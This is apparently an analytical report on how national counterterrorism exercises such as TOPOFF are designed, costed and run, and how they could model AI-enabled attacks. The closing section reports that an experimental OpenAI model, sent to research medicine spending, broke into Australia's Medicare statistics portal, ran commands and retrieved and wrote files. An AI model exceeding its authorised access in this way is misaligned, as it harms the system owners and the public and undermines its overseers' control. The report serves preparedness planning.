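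Running an exercise past the breaking point shows which part of the system fails, not just that the system is under strain. People need to know this before they buy equipment or train staff. In 2011, officials found that parts of the process for tracking and assigning resources might not handle all the requests required by Fugate's strategy of pushing supplies forward.

Fugate wanted the system to break visibly, and the inspectors reported that it did, but their example is a weakness that officials expected to become a failure. FEMA also said that the functional exercise had met seven of its eight objectives, most of which were to demonstrate an ability, such as feeding and sheltering the affected population. It is hard to see how the system could break and still demonstrate nearly all of these abilities, unless meeting an objective meant little more than practising the task.

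An earthquake also makes it easy to write a plausible scenario in which resources run out. The simulated earthquake had a magnitude of 7.7 and affected eight states. A terrorist attack has to be very large to have the same effect, and the planners have to explain how the terrorists carried it out.

### Plausibility

FEMA asks for scenarios that are plausible, realistic and challenging. A scenario can usefully be called plausible if each event could follow from the events before it, given what the attackers and responders can do and what the law allows. The events need not be likely. For example, a major earthquake in the Mississippi valley is plausible, though improbable in any one year.

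TOPOFF 3 seems to have passed this test on the attackers' side, or at least the inspectors recorded no specific complaint about it. The complaints were about the response, such as the early arrival of federal teams. Some participants said the lack of a realistic or plausible sequence of events had made it harder to meet their objectives. In New Jersey, federal agencies deployed a 10,000-bed mobile hospital that the state was not ready to use, and participants cited it as an example of help they had not requested.

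The clearest problem was the Defense Department's participation. The department wanted to practise its growing role in domestic emergencies, but federal military help normally comes only after a state has exhausted its own resources. State planners told the DHS Office of Inspector General that the attacks would not have exhausted theirs, and that the scenario had "created an artificiality" so that the department could take part. The inspectors agreed that the military task forces sent to both states would most likely not have gone in a real event. The states' own National Guard teams, which specialise in weapons of mass destruction, would have come first.

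Planners want to follow a threat wherever it would lead, but they also want to give every agency that has committed staff and money something useful to do. Following the threat strictly will leave some agencies idle for the week, so to guarantee every agency a role, planners have to distort either the attack or the response. In TOPOFF 3, they could have made the attacks large enough to exhaust two states' resources, but that would have required far more capable terrorists. They kept the attacks smaller and brought in the military anyway.

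The inspectors pointed out that federal grants make it harder every year to write a scenario that justifies calling in the Defense Department. The grants improve a state's ability to cope, so a state that has spent them well may no longer need military help with an attack that would once have required it.

Some artificiality may be worth accepting. The Defense Department placed a representative in the federal centre that worked with private companies during the exercise, and both sides learned about each other's responsibilities. Officials who have met in an exercise will probably work together faster in a real crisis, even if the reason for their meeting was contrived. But a contrived scenario can mislead people who forget that it was contrived. Anyone who concluded from TOPOFF 3 that military teams reach a stricken state within days would be relying on an assumption that the planners wrote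 into the scenario.

The inspectors recommended more realistic and plausible scenarios, and also recommended involving the Defense Department early so that it could achieve its goals. These recommendations conflict, but the inspectors allowed the department's participation to be simulated, which can resolve the conflict. A controller can play the military liaison officer, and if the state never runs out of resources, nobody has to send a task force.

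An AI-enabled attack is more likely to fail the test on the attackers' side. The Universal Adversary is compiled from tactics that terrorists are known to have used, which stops planners from inventing capabilities but limits them to what has been done before. For example, the 2005 manual lists 43 attacks by lone actors or small groups between 1998 and 2004, of which 14 involved biological agents. Someone working alone has the fewest colleagues to ask for help and so might gain the most from an AI system, but a record that ends in 2004 can't show how much. Planners who stick to the record will leave AI out, so to include it they need other evidence of what attackers could do.

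### Scripted and player-driven play

In a fully scripted exercise, the next inject arrives whatever the players do. FEMA's 2020 manual says the events list ensures that "necessary events happen so that all objectives are met", and that controllers typically use it to keep players "within predefined boundaries". Scripting gives every agency a turn, lets crews and volunteers know when to turn up, and allows evaluators to compare what different teams did with the same information. However, good decisions by the players don't change what happens next. Even if officials in New Jersey had closed an airport on the first day, the plague would still have reached Canada if that was in the script.

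In player-driven play, the story depends on what the players do. The 2005 manual describes doing this with a red team, a group that plays the attackers and adapts to the players' moves. The planners keep the red team's operators out of most planning meetings, and the operators choose their methods using only public information, so that they don't know more about the police than real terrorists would. The events list then contains many contingent injects, and the controllers use only some of them. TOPOFF 2000 also experimented with letting its players drive events.

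Planners have to write much more if the players' choices change the story. Suppose an exercise has five points at which the players can do one of two things. In a scripted exercise, where their choices make no difference, the planners write six stretches of story, one before the first decision and one after each. If every choice changes what follows, they need one stretch before the first decision, two after it, then four, eight, 16 and 32, which makes 63. They can reduce this by letting some of the paths rejoin or by improvising during play, though improvisation requires experienced controllers.

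TOPOFF 3's organisers wanted an adversary that could adapt. The intelligence play gave analysts ambiguous, changing information to react to, but the attacks were fixed in advance.

A compromise is to script what the attackers do and calculate the consequences. FEMA recommends computer models for things that an exercise can't reproduce, such as the spread of a disease. If a state hands out antibiotics a day earlier than expected, controllers can use the model to lower the number of patients they report the next morning. The state's decision affects the outcome, and the hospitals still have patients to treat. This works less well for the early steps of a harm chain, where the players' success may mean that there are no patients at all.

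### An events list for an AI-enabled incident

The extract below is invented. It continues the example of a group that wants to poison people in a city and covers only what responders would see. Its layout simplifies a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* on the State of Massachusetts's website and adds a last column for the assumptions about AI behind each inject.

| Inject | Controller's role | What the players learn | Expected action | AI capability presupposed |
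|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Day 1, 08:30 | Chemical distributor telephones the state police | Intruders have been in the company's computers, and a consignment of a toxic chemical is missing | Police alert the FBI and the state's cyber-security office | None; people could have done this without AI |
| 2. Day 1, 14:00 | AI company e-mails the FBI | The company has closed the account of a user whom its system had helped with a plan involving both hacking and chemicals | FBI looks for a connection with the theft | Helping someone to join steps from different fields into a workable plan |
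| 3. Day 3, 07:45 | Hospital telephones the health department | Nine people from one building have the same symptoms | Health department asks other hospitals about similar cases | None visible, but the story assumes that AI helped untrained people to get this far |
| 4. Day 3, 08:20 | Simulated television news | A recording in the governor's voice tells residents to leave the city; the governor never said it | Governor's office issues a correction | Imitating a particular person's voice |
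| 5. Day 3, 09:30 | Computer staff at three hospitals telephone the cyber-security office | All three hospitals lose access to patient records within ten minutes | Hospitals switch to paper and agree where to send ambulances | Timing attacks on several networks to fit events elsewhere |
| 6. Day 3, 11:00 | The same computer staff | Whenever they shut the intruders out, the intruders return within minutes | State asks for federal specialists | Adapting to defenders faster than they can respond |
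| 7. Day 3, 13:00, only if nobody has linked injects 1 and 3 | Chemical distributor telephones the police again | The company asks whether anyone has found its consignment | Police tell the health department which chemical is missing | None |

Injects 1 and 7 would work equally well in an exercise without AI. Inject 4 depends on AI, but the planners can check it themselves by making a recording, with the governor's permission, and playing it to her staff.

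Planners can partly check injects 5 and 6. AI developers and public institutes test how well models can hack, and planners could ask them whether the results make an attack on this scale plausible. But a test of hacking alone would probably not show whether an AI system could time its attacks to the arrival of patients. Success against a test network also would not prove that it could keep outpacing the staff of a real hospital.

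Injects 2 and 3 have the least support. Because testers mostly examine each field separately, nobody appears to have measured how much AI helps a group carry a plan from one field to another. Inject 3 is easier to overlook because no AI appears in it. A doctor who sees nine patients doesn't need to know how the attackers got the chemical or learned to use it. But there would be no patients if the group needed AI to get that far and AI could not have helped enough.

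Every event in a script is also certain to happen. In the earlier three-step example, a group with AI help succeeded about 34% of the time, but on an events list it succeeds every time. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out how hospitals would cope, but the result doesn't show how likely the attack is. A hospital that does badly at inject 6 learns about its own computers and staff and gets no new evidence that such an attack could happen.

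Planners could deal with this by keeping the last column in the real list and running the doubtful injects in two versions, one in which the intruders return within minutes and one in which they return the next day. If the hospitals do equally well in both, the attackers' speed makes little difference to them. If they cope only with the slower version, the attackers' speed is a capability that somebody should measure.

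## Surprise and advance notice

An exercise can follow a fixed script without the players knowing what is in it. The organisers of TOPOFF 2000 tried to surprise their players, while those of TOPOFF 2, three years later, explained the scenario beforehand. As a result, the two exercises tested different things.

### What players knew in 2000

Congress had urged the government to hold TOPOFF 2000 without notice, but officials announced the exercise on 27 April 2000, about three weeks before the simulated attacks, in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Emergency Management Agency to Conduct Domestic Counterterrorism Exercises* (2000). They named Denver and Portsmouth as the sites, said there would be a chemical and a biological attack, and gave a ten-day window in May, but withheld the exact dates and the details.

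Some players knew more, including Richard Hoffman and Jane Norton of Colorado's health department, who had hints about the probable weekend and the possible diseases. *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) explains that these hints allowed them to start preparing about eight weeks ahead. The department assigned 25 of its 1,050 employees to response teams and turned conference rooms into a command centre. Hoffman, the state epidemiologist, guessed anthrax or bubonic plague in *A Plague on All Your Houses*, which the Denver newspaper Westword published just before the exercise.

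The organisers also had to share the secret with some people, because each agency's part of the scenario needed a planner who understood that agency. The National Response Team's *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) calls them "trusted agents". The team, a committee of 16 federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical spills, had trusted agents in the Environmental Protection Agency and the Coast Guard.

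### The mustard gas in Portsmouth

American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism* gives Portsmouth fire chief Ricky Plummer's account of the city's exercise. It simulated a van exploding and releasing mustard gas at 8:30 on Saturday 20 May, as runners registered for a 5-kilometre race at the port. Local volunteers played the 200 contaminated people his crews found: 51 dead, 110 who needed an ambulance and 39 who could walk. Professional make-up artists made some of them look as if they had lost arms.

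The crews did not know which chemical they were facing. According to Cole (2000), in *Terrorism*, they had to identify and contain it, protect themselves and decide how to treat the victims. Several police officers and firefighters contaminated themselves during the rescue. A no-notice exercise can reveal this kind of mistake, since people who already know about the gas are likely to put on protective suits first.

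Other results depended on preparation. Plummer concluded that mutual aid, in which neighbouring towns lend each other crews, "works very well", as 38 ambulances and about 40 fire engines and ladder trucks came. But Portsmouth had known since September that it would take part. Plummer had used the time to line up more than 40 sources of help in three states, and the crews knew they would receive overtime pay, so nobody learned how many ambulances would have come on an ordinary Saturday. The National Response Team similarly thought that the Environmental Protection Agency's operations centre, which worked well, might not find staff so quickly on a real weekend.

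Surprise was more useful for testing who would tell whom. The plan relied on somebody reporting the explosion to the National Response Center, the government's contact point for chemical spills, which would then alert the other agencies. Instead, several agencies heard late or through other channels, some officials learned of events from the exercise's simulated television news, and controllers had to prompt the call to the National Response Team. In an open exercise, everyone knows about the attack in advance, so a failure to pass on the news does much less damage.

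The organisers also wanted the players' decisions to shape events. When federal officials left bodies at the scene for a long time and expressed no sympathy at a press conference, the simulated news reported that the families were suing. Other consequences came from the players themselves. The Coast Guard asked the Defense Department for a Marine Corps unit that handles chemical and biological incidents. The president then declared a disaster earlier than the planners had expected, and the Defense Department rejected the request because it now had to come through FEMA. The unit deployed almost 24 hours late, and a scriptwriter would probably not have thought of a disaster declaration causing such a delay.

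### The plague in Denver

The Denver attack began on Wednesday 17 May at the city's centre for the performing arts. Salon's *The battle over bio-terror* (2000) describes a mannequin that pumped plague bacteria into the air ducts during a Puccini opera. Pneumonic plague takes two or three days to cause symptoms, so active play started that Saturday, when patients with what looked like flu began to fill the hospitals.

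Health officials recognised the outbreak without much trouble. Hoffman and Norton write that the difficulty was tracking cases at each of the Denver area's 22 acute-care hospitals, because the infection-control staff who normally report cases were too busy. The ease of recognition is weak evidence of how fast the department would recognise a real attack, because the department had been expecting a simulated one and its epidemiologist had already named plague as a candidate. The April announcement had also listed one chemical and one biological attack, so anyone who heard about the gas in Portsmouth could infer that Denver's attack would be biological.

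Hospital staff were in a more realistic position, because early plague resembles a cold. Stephen Cantrill, an emergency doctor who took part, and his colleagues counted employees as exposed if they had been within two feet of a patient while not wearing protective gear. Cantrill explains in *Lack of preparation for bioterrorism puts health workers at risk* (2000) that the number reached dozens before the hospital would have detected the attack. He saw no easy solution, since staff can't "dress up like spacemen" for every patient with a cough.

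The outbreak then grew quickly. The table gives the totals that Hoffman and Norton report; the last column divides deaths by cases.

| End of | Cases reported | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (20 May) | 783 | 123 | 16 |
| Day 2 (21 May) | 1,871 | 389 | 21 |
| Day 3 (22 May) | 3,700 | 950 | 26 |

New cases rose from 783 on the first day to 1,088 on the second and 1,829 on the third. At least 780 of the 3,700 patients had caught the disease from another person. Bennett (2006), in *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, gives the same number of cases but 2,000 deaths. Hoffman and Norton are the better source because their department kept the count during play, although Bennett's figure may include deaths that controllers added after the third day.

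The organisers produced most of the figures. Only three real hospitals took part, and the other 13 that reported cases on the first day existed only on paper. The patients, medical records and antibiotics were also simulated, but state employees did analyse laboratory specimens, interview people playing patients, draft legal orders and pack the mock medicine for a clinic. They also made real decisions, but with better information than they would have had in a real epidemic. Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole (2001) point out in *Plague on Your City* that several kinds of data that arrived as injects would not have been readily available. Simulated hospitals, unlike real ones, never fail to report their figures, so officials in a real outbreak would probably have had to make decisions with an incomplete count.

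Most decisions came out of conference calls, which had many participants and became inefficient, though not useless. Hoffman and Norton would have preferred meetings in one large room, but each agency was most comfortable in its own command centre. Hoffman and Norton thought lines of authority were clear, while Inglesby and colleagues describe leadership and the role of authorities as uncertain. Both accounts may be accurate, because officials can know their own powers and still leave outsiders, or each other, unsure who will make the next decision. Inglesby and colleagues also report that many health officials were exhausted as the exercise went on, and that hopelessness spread among officials and hospital staff.

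The governor's emergency committee had to decide who should receive preventive antibiotics. It could treat only people who had been in close contact with infectious patients, or a wider group of all health workers, emergency crews and public safety workers, along with their families. The committee chose the wider group, though not unanimously, because it needed the workers to come to work. This choice is reasonable if the medicine lasts, but Bennett reports that shortages had begun by the third day after the release.

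Containment was harder because the hospitals had too few empty rooms to isolate each patient, and the department had too few trained interviewers to trace the people around them, as health workers normally would. The state therefore ordered everyone in metropolitan Denver, about two million people, to stay at home. Officials then turned to finding staff, beds and equipment for the hospitals. But essential workers still had to go out and needed antibiotics and protective equipment, and other households would need food within days. Hoffman and Norton doubt that a blanket order could work unless officials solve these problems first. The National Response Team adds that officials mostly presented the restrictions as voluntary, so residents may not have known they were under an order.

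By the third day, Hoffman and Norton had learned what they call their most important lesson, that hospitals will keep filling up unless controlling the spread of disease gets as much effort as treating the sick. They could learn this despite expecting the attack, because the lesson concerns what happened after they had recognised the plague.

### The parallel exercise around Washington

On the same Saturday, a dirty bomb exploded at St Elizabeth's Hospital in Washington and caused more than 20 casualties. On Sunday morning, another caused more than 100 at a sports arena in Maryland. On Monday afternoon, the players found and raided the place where the terrorists had built the bombs.

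The Department of Justice announced National Capital Region 2000 as a separate exercise that would run at the same time as TOPOFF. But according to the National Response Team, planners had designed it as the third part of TOPOFF, and senior managers separated the two late in the preparations. The team thought the separation made TOPOFF less effective and more artificial. State and local agencies around Washington participated for only part of a day.

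If the exercises had stayed together, federal officials would have faced three kinds of weapon in three places in one weekend, and might have had to work out whether one group was responsible. Nobody had to discover a connection between Denver and Portsmouth, because the April announcement had used one name for both.

### TOPOFF 2's seminars

For TOPOFF 2, the organisers introduced participants to the scenario beforehand. They held seminars on emergency public information, dirty-bomb response, bioterrorism, and national direction and control. In another seminar, top officials from 25 agencies and the Canadian government discussed how they would manage the attacks. The full-scale exercise came last. The *TOPOFF 2 After Action Summary Report* (2003) calls this a "building-block" approach and says participants at all levels found it enormously valuable for their preparedness. That is good evidence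 that people liked the seminars, but it does not measure whether the seminars improved their response.

The same summary shows a drawback of the briefings. After the explosion in Seattle, many responders "artificially had the knowledge" that the bomb was radiological. In a real explosion, firefighters would see smoke and injured people, and would probably rush in before somebody took a reading and found the radiation. In the exercise, the incident commander had to protect them from a danger they had not yet had any way to detect. The organisers could still study how commanders balanced the safety of crews against the speed of the rescue, but they could not find out how long crews would have worked in radioactive dust before anyone detected the radiation.

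Critics had warned about advance notice. In *Simulated Bio-Attacks, "Dirty Nukes" Hit Today*, published as TOPOFF 2 began, homeland-security consultant Frank Hoffman called the exercise "too big and too scripted". He said emergency crews in the 2000 exercise had unknowingly taken the simulated plague home, whereas crews who expect plague arrive in protective suits. Some senior Bush administration officials had also met to decide their responses in advance, so their stand-ins only had to carry out a plan. Stephen Prior of the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, objected that this removed the pressure of making decisions while others wait.

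### Learning against testing

An open exercise is better for learning. People who have never thought about plague are unlikely to learn much from being overwhelmed by a simulated outbreak, and if they perform badly, evaluators can't easily tell whether the plan was poor or nobody had read it. Surprise can also stop an exercise early. If no doctor recognises the disease, nobody gets to practise handing out antibiotics unless a controller reveals the answer. An open exercise may also attract more senior people. The organisers of TOPOFF 2 report more sustained play by top officials than in 2000. They don't attribute this to the notice, but notice does make it easier for a cabinet secretary to keep the week free.

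A no-notice exercise is better for testing anything that depends on surprise, such as recognising the attack, alerting others, calling in staff, and acting before the facts are clear. A briefing removes these steps or makes them much easier, so an announced exercise can't measure how well people would have done them.

Briefing players in advance doesn't give a hospital more beds or telephone lines. Despite eight weeks of preparation, Colorado ran out of isolation rooms. In TOPOFF 2, players who knew the scenario still had trouble with the telephones and with requesting medicine from the national stockpile, a process that had looked clear on paper. An open exercise can therefore provide good evidence about problems of capacity and procedure, but much weaker evidence about problems of recognition.

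Organisers can give some advance notice and keep some surprise by choosing which facts to hide, and from whom. The people in charge of safety need to know everything, and a hospital needs to know that actors will arrive that month, but the nurse on duty doesn't need to know which disease they will pretend to have. TOPOFF 2000 came close to this, except that the state officials responsible for recognising the disease had hints about what it would be.

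Organisers can also hold the surprise exercise first. Suppose a hospital with no warning takes 30 hours to report a cluster of patients. It then receives the seminars, and six months later it takes six hours to report a different disease. The organisers have trained the staff and learned roughly how much faster a prepared hospital is. If they had held only the second exercise, they might have believed that any hospital could report in six hours.

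A comparison between places would be stronger still, and TOPOFF 2000 nearly allowed one. The organisers chose Denver partly because it had received federal training for such attacks, and Portsmouth partly because it had not. But they simulated attacks with different weapons in the two cities, so nobody can say how much of the difference in performance came from the training. Simulating the same attack in two similar cities would have shown the effect of training more clearly, though it would have put less varied demands on the federal government.

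Advance notice suits some purposes, such as checking whether procedures are feasible, because people who have had time to read a procedure are better able to say what is wrong with it. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* describes an exercise that the press office of South Korea's disease control agency held for this purpose. The office shared its scenarios, on Ebola and avian influenza, two weeks beforehand and added a red team to look for weaknesses.

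### Recognising an AI-enabled attack

Responders to an AI-enabled attack may have to work out whether AI is involved and whether two distant incidents are part of the same plot. If the organisers invite players to "an exercise on AI-enabled terrorism", they have already told them that AI is involved. The players are then in the same position as the firefighters in Seattle, who took precautions against radiation before anyone had detected it.

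Testing whether players recognise an AI system's involvement is useful only if recognising it would change what they do. A doctor treats a poisoned patient the same way whoever planned the poisoning. But investigators who suspect that an AI system helped can ask its developer for the suspect's other conversations, and network engineers who suspect it can prepare for intruders who come back within minutes. In the invented events list for a poisoning, the AI company e-mails the FBI on the first day and reveals the connection. The organisers could hold that message back until investigators ask the company for information, and record how long they take to ask.

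The guest list can also reveal the scenario. If engineers from an AI company are in the command centre, participants will look for signs of AI. The organisers could have a controller play the company by telephone, or invite its staff regularly, including to exercises that don't involve AI.

A fair test also needs incidents that have nothing to do with AI, because a team that blames AI for everything will never miss a case. Suppose that a team correctly identifies 70% of the incidents in which AI played a part, and wrongly suspects AI in 20% of the others. If only 10 of 1,000 real incidents involve AI, the team will identify seven of them and raise 198 false alarms, so about 97% of its suspicions will be wrong. An exercise with a single incident that everyone knows is AI-enabled can't reveal this problem.

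Real outbreaks give some idea of how rare such cases can be. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 1,099 outbreak investigations by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention between 1988 and 1999. Investigators considered a deliberate cause in six, and reports of those six were up to 26 days late. The proportion of attacks that involve AI could be quite different, but a delay that long would last longer than a four-day exercise. To test recognition, organisers may have to send out the first clues weeks before the main event, as they did for the intelligence analysts in TOPOFF 3.

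Testing whether agencies can link two distant incidents is harder, because players assume that everything in one exercise is connected. In 2000 the Washington exercise was kept separate from TOPOFF, which suggests a solution. Organisers could run two exercises in the same week, under different names and with different sponsors, and plant one shared clue, such as the same AI account in the records of a chemical theft in one state and a hospital break-in in another. Only a few trusted agents would know about the link. If nobody compared the records, the organisers would learn that the agencies can miss such a connection.

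Planners must give up secrecy where it would endanger the public. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Emergency Management Agency Domestic Counterterrorism Exercise Begins* (2000), an advisory for the exercise's first day, told the press and public that the activity they might see was not real. An unannounced, faked recording of a governor telling people to leave a city could start a real evacuation, so controllers should play it only to the governor's staff, on a closed channel. Any public warning also reaches the players, but it can be vague. If a state announces several exercises for the year without giving their subjects, residents will know that the actors in the street are part of an exercise, and the players will still have to work out what has happened.

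## Who takes part and what it costs

Somebody has to release the players from their ordinary work and pay for their time. The first three TOPOFF exercises grew each time, with more than 6,500 people taking part in 2000, 8,500 in 2003 and more than 10,000 in 2005, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned* (2009). News reports put the cost of the 2003 exercise at $16 million. The 2005 exercise, TOPOFF 3, has the best-documented costs because government inspectors asked participants what they had spent.

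### The cost of TOPOFF 3

The organising office had spent $21.5 million by July 2005, according to figures its contractor gave the DHS Office of Inspector General. The table groups the costs by activity.

| Activity | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale exercise | 13.1 | 61% |
| Virtual News Network | 2.5 | 12% |
| Seminars on chemical and biochemical attacks and public affairs | 1.8 | 8% |
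| Command post exercise (a functional exercise for federal agencies) | 1.1 | 5% |
| Information technology | 1.0 | 5% |
| Cyber exercise | 0.7 | 3% |
| Planning and after-action conferences | 0.6 | 3% |
| Three-day game on long-term recovery | 0.4 | 2% |
| Distance-learning exercise | 0.3 | 1% |

The simulated television network cost more than three times as much as the cyber exercise. The command post exercise cost about a twelfth as much as the full-scale exercise, and the recovery game cost less than a thirtieth as much.

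Host states had to agree in advance to pay their own costs out of federal preparedness grants. Connecticut spent about $1 million of grant money that it would otherwise have used for its own exercises. Its employees also put in about 15,000 hours, which the state valued at another $1 million. New Jersey spent $937,264 from the same kinds of grant and $500,000 from federal health grants. It estimated its salary costs at about $450,000, but that covers only four departments and the governor's office during the week of the exercise, and the state and its partners had been preparing for well over a year. Connecticut's hours include planning, so the two states' labor figures aren't directly comparable.

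The inspectors thought it prudent to make states pay from their grants, because this strengthened the states' commitment, but suggested that the organisers consider reimbursing some staff costs. The rule probably also discouraged states with no grant money to spare from taking part.

Nobody knows how much the federal government spent in total. The inspectors asked at least five agencies for estimates and received two, which were about $500,000 from FEMA and about $18,500 from the Department of Veterans Affairs. They recommended that the organising office collect such figures in future. The office replied that this was a job for the GAO, the White House budget office or Congress, and the inspectors disagreed. The known costs add up to nearly $26 million, but this excludes most of the 27 federal departments and agencies, all the companies, and the British and Canadian exercises. A national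 exercise can displace smaller ones, as it did in Connecticut, and without a full total officials can't easily judge whether it is worth more than the exercises it displaces.

Subcontractors and consultants accounted for $8.8 million of the organising office's spending, or 41%. The main contractor had worked on the series since TOPOFF 2, and officials said they could not have run the exercise without it. The inspectors worried that its knowledge would be lost if it left. The office answered that hiring temporary staff would cost too much and that the federal employees who directed the contractor held the necessary knowledge. The claim about federal employees seems inconsistent with the officials' statement that they could not have run the exercise without the contractor. An exercise on AI would probably increase this dependence, because planners would also need outside specialists to tell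 them what current systems can do.

### What a large exercise reveals

TOPOFF 3 involved 257 organisations: 27 federal, 30 state, 44 local and 156 private. That makes 32,896 pairs that might need to talk to each other, compared with 45 pairs among ten organisations. Someone has to work out which pairs need to talk, although most never do.

The secure messaging system could not handle the volume of information, and the agencies had no standard format for reports. As a result, some state requests for help went through without either of the two senior federal officials responsible for the response knowing. Federal agencies also often cancelled missions without properly notifying state and local authorities.

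Players confused the two officials' jobs as well. The Principal Federal Official represents the Secretary of Homeland Security and keeps him informed, but has no direct authority over other officials. The Federal Coordinating Officer, whom the president appoints, can direct federal agencies to support a state. At one site, the Principal Federal Official staffed his office with people from his own agency, who kept treating him as its head and focused their support on its concerns. In Washington, a policy advisory group came under pressure to give leaders news updates instead, which was another centre's job.

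A tabletop exercise with a handful of people can't overload a messaging system. Organisers can reproduce some of the load with injects, as they did in 2011, but a controller who plays a dozen agencies won't be confused about which of them is in charge. Real officials are more likely to be confused, especially when the written plan differs from what they usually do.

The exercise's size and an unfamiliar plan both contributed to the confusion in TOPOFF 3. The government had released its new National Response Plan only three months earlier, and some participants fell back on the plans it replaced. A much smaller and cheaper exercise in February 2005 might have shown that people didn't yet know the new plan.

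The exercise involved 10,000 people, but the inspectors pointed out that its design gave neighbouring states no opportunity to observe or take part, although they would probably have had a role in a real attack. The organising office replied that rescue teams from Massachusetts had taken part and that observers had come from New York and Pennsylvania. But a real outbreak of plague in two New Jersey counties close to New York City would have required New York to take part in the response.

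### Absent players

The more organisations an exercise needs, the greater the risk that some won't take part. Under the April 2007 plan for the national exercise programme, federal departments were to budget for its top tier of exercises and be ready to make their heads or deputies available. That August, ten weeks before TOPOFF 4, some departments had still not named an executive to the steering committee, and Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff asked them to do so. Some still had not when the exercise ended.

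Members of the committee told the DHS Office of Inspector General that people had come to see the exercises as too focused on DHS's objectives and of minimal value. That view may have been partly self-fulfilling, because a department that sends no planners can't get its own objectives into the scenario. The 2007 plan also described "exercise fatigue", which sets in when repeated exercises draw on the same limited staff and gets worse when nothing improves afterwards.

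The rules were no stronger in practice four years later, in the 2011 earthquake exercise. The programme required agencies to take part or simulate their activities, but two did neither during the functional exercise. FEMA officials were unsure whether they were absent because of real disasters. No rule set how much an agency had to contribute, so contributions varied greatly among the 43 that took part.

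Tornadoes and floods certainly caused other gaps that year, keeping out four states and a FEMA region. One official called the effect of the disasters "immeasurable". FEMA needed its national coordination centre for the real emergencies, so it moved the exercise to a simulation centre and other rooms at its headquarters. Staff with less training and experience filled in for colleagues working on the floods, and sometimes had to ask them for help. Some people tried to work on both the exercise and the real response. FEMA also cut the night shift, which led to poor handovers between shifts.

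According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, FEMA said the earlier workshop on state resources made up for some of the loss. The absent states were also due to join the later exercise on recovery. Those events could preserve much of the planning, but they couldn't show how four flooded states would have dealt with an earthquake. The substitutes may have made the exercise more realistic, because FEMA's most experienced staff would have been just as busy with the floods if the earthquake had really struck that week.

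COVID-19 disrupted the 2020 exercise more, and FEMA cancelled most of it. FEMA did not make cyber-attacks the main theme again for six years, so the country held no complete national exercise mainly about them between 2012 and 2026. A small tabletop can move to another month, but a national exercise is harder to reschedule because it has to fit the calendars of governors, federal departments and companies.

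An exercise on AI would face a similar risk. The organisers would most want the developer staff who investigate misbehaving AI systems to take part, and a serious real incident would call those staff away.

### Preparation time and the pace of AI

The organising office began working out the criteria for TOPOFF 3 in June 2003, 22 months before the exercise. Its officials said planning started about 20 months before. This was a sensible length of time for an exercise on plague and mustard gas, since neither changed much during that time.

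AI systems change much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the median time a model spends as the best available is about seven weeks. At that rate, the best model would change 13 or 14 times in 22 months. Each new best model may be only slightly better than the last, so the number of changes exaggerates how often a scenario becomes obsolete. But a scenario written 22 months before an exercise, based on the best model at the time, would describe an old model when the exercise began.

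Much of the planning would still be usable after newer AI models came out. The responders' telephone numbers, the hospitals' procedures for working on paper and who commands whom don't depend on which model is most capable. The planners could therefore settle the sites, objectives and most of the events list early, and decide near the end what the attackers' AI system can do. They could also describe a capability instead of naming a model. For example, the inject "The intruders return within minutes" would remain usable after the model that inspired it was out of date.

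TOPOFF 3 began the day after its last planning conference. An AI exercise would need a longer gap so that specialists could check the scenario's assumptions against recent tests and writers could amend the list of events. It would also need people with the authority to cut an event that no longer makes sense, even if an agency has already planned its week around it.

Smaller exercises could fill the gaps between the national ones. TOPOFF 3's organisers could have run more than 30 games like the one on recovery for the price of the full-scale exercise. These games would not overload any real communication system, but organisers could hold one every few months with an up-to-date scenario.

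### Companies as players

TOPOFF 3 involved 156 private organisations and 101 public ones. The private organisations included companies that would have to keep operating during an attack and could supply things the government lacked. The organisers put a group of private-sector representatives inside the federal centre that communicates with industry, and both host states tested a business liaison post in their emergency centres.

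The companies nonetheless concluded that the information they got from the federal government was "slow and of insufficient quantity". During the planning, some did not know which of two federal centres to call. The government also had no reliable way to receive information from the companies.

The existing channels also had drawbacks. Companies could join information-sharing centres for their industries, but the one for financial services charged between $750 and $50,000 a year for anything above basic membership. An FBI network was free but required a criminal records check. Some businesses also feared that others would misuse their commercial secrets. An AI developer would have at least as much reason to worry, since the records investigators want might reveal how its unreleased models work.

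Relations with companies then got worse. The exercise division had managed the working group for companies in TOPOFF 3, but nobody was clearly responsible for it in TOPOFF 4, and the organisers did not plan or budget for recruiting companies. Companies formed their own ideas about their roles, which didn't match the government's. Afterwards they asked the organisers to recruit them earlier and explain what each type of organisation was expected to do. The organisers had evidently not turned what they learned about working with companies in 2005 into standard practice by 2007.

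An AI developer would need an especially clear description of its role, because it could have several. It might hold records of a suspect's conversations, be able to close the suspect's account, or advise officials on what a model can do. It might also have caused the incident, as OpenAI did twice in the summer of 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account of what followed. The model found a way into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached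 medical records. The company's review also found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies, two of them state bodies, although not all of it was a break-in.

The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on e-mails and text messages that a minister presented to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also dates the unauthorised access to June.

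| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the intrusion while reviewing earlier tests | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the country's cyber-intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 89 |
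| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |

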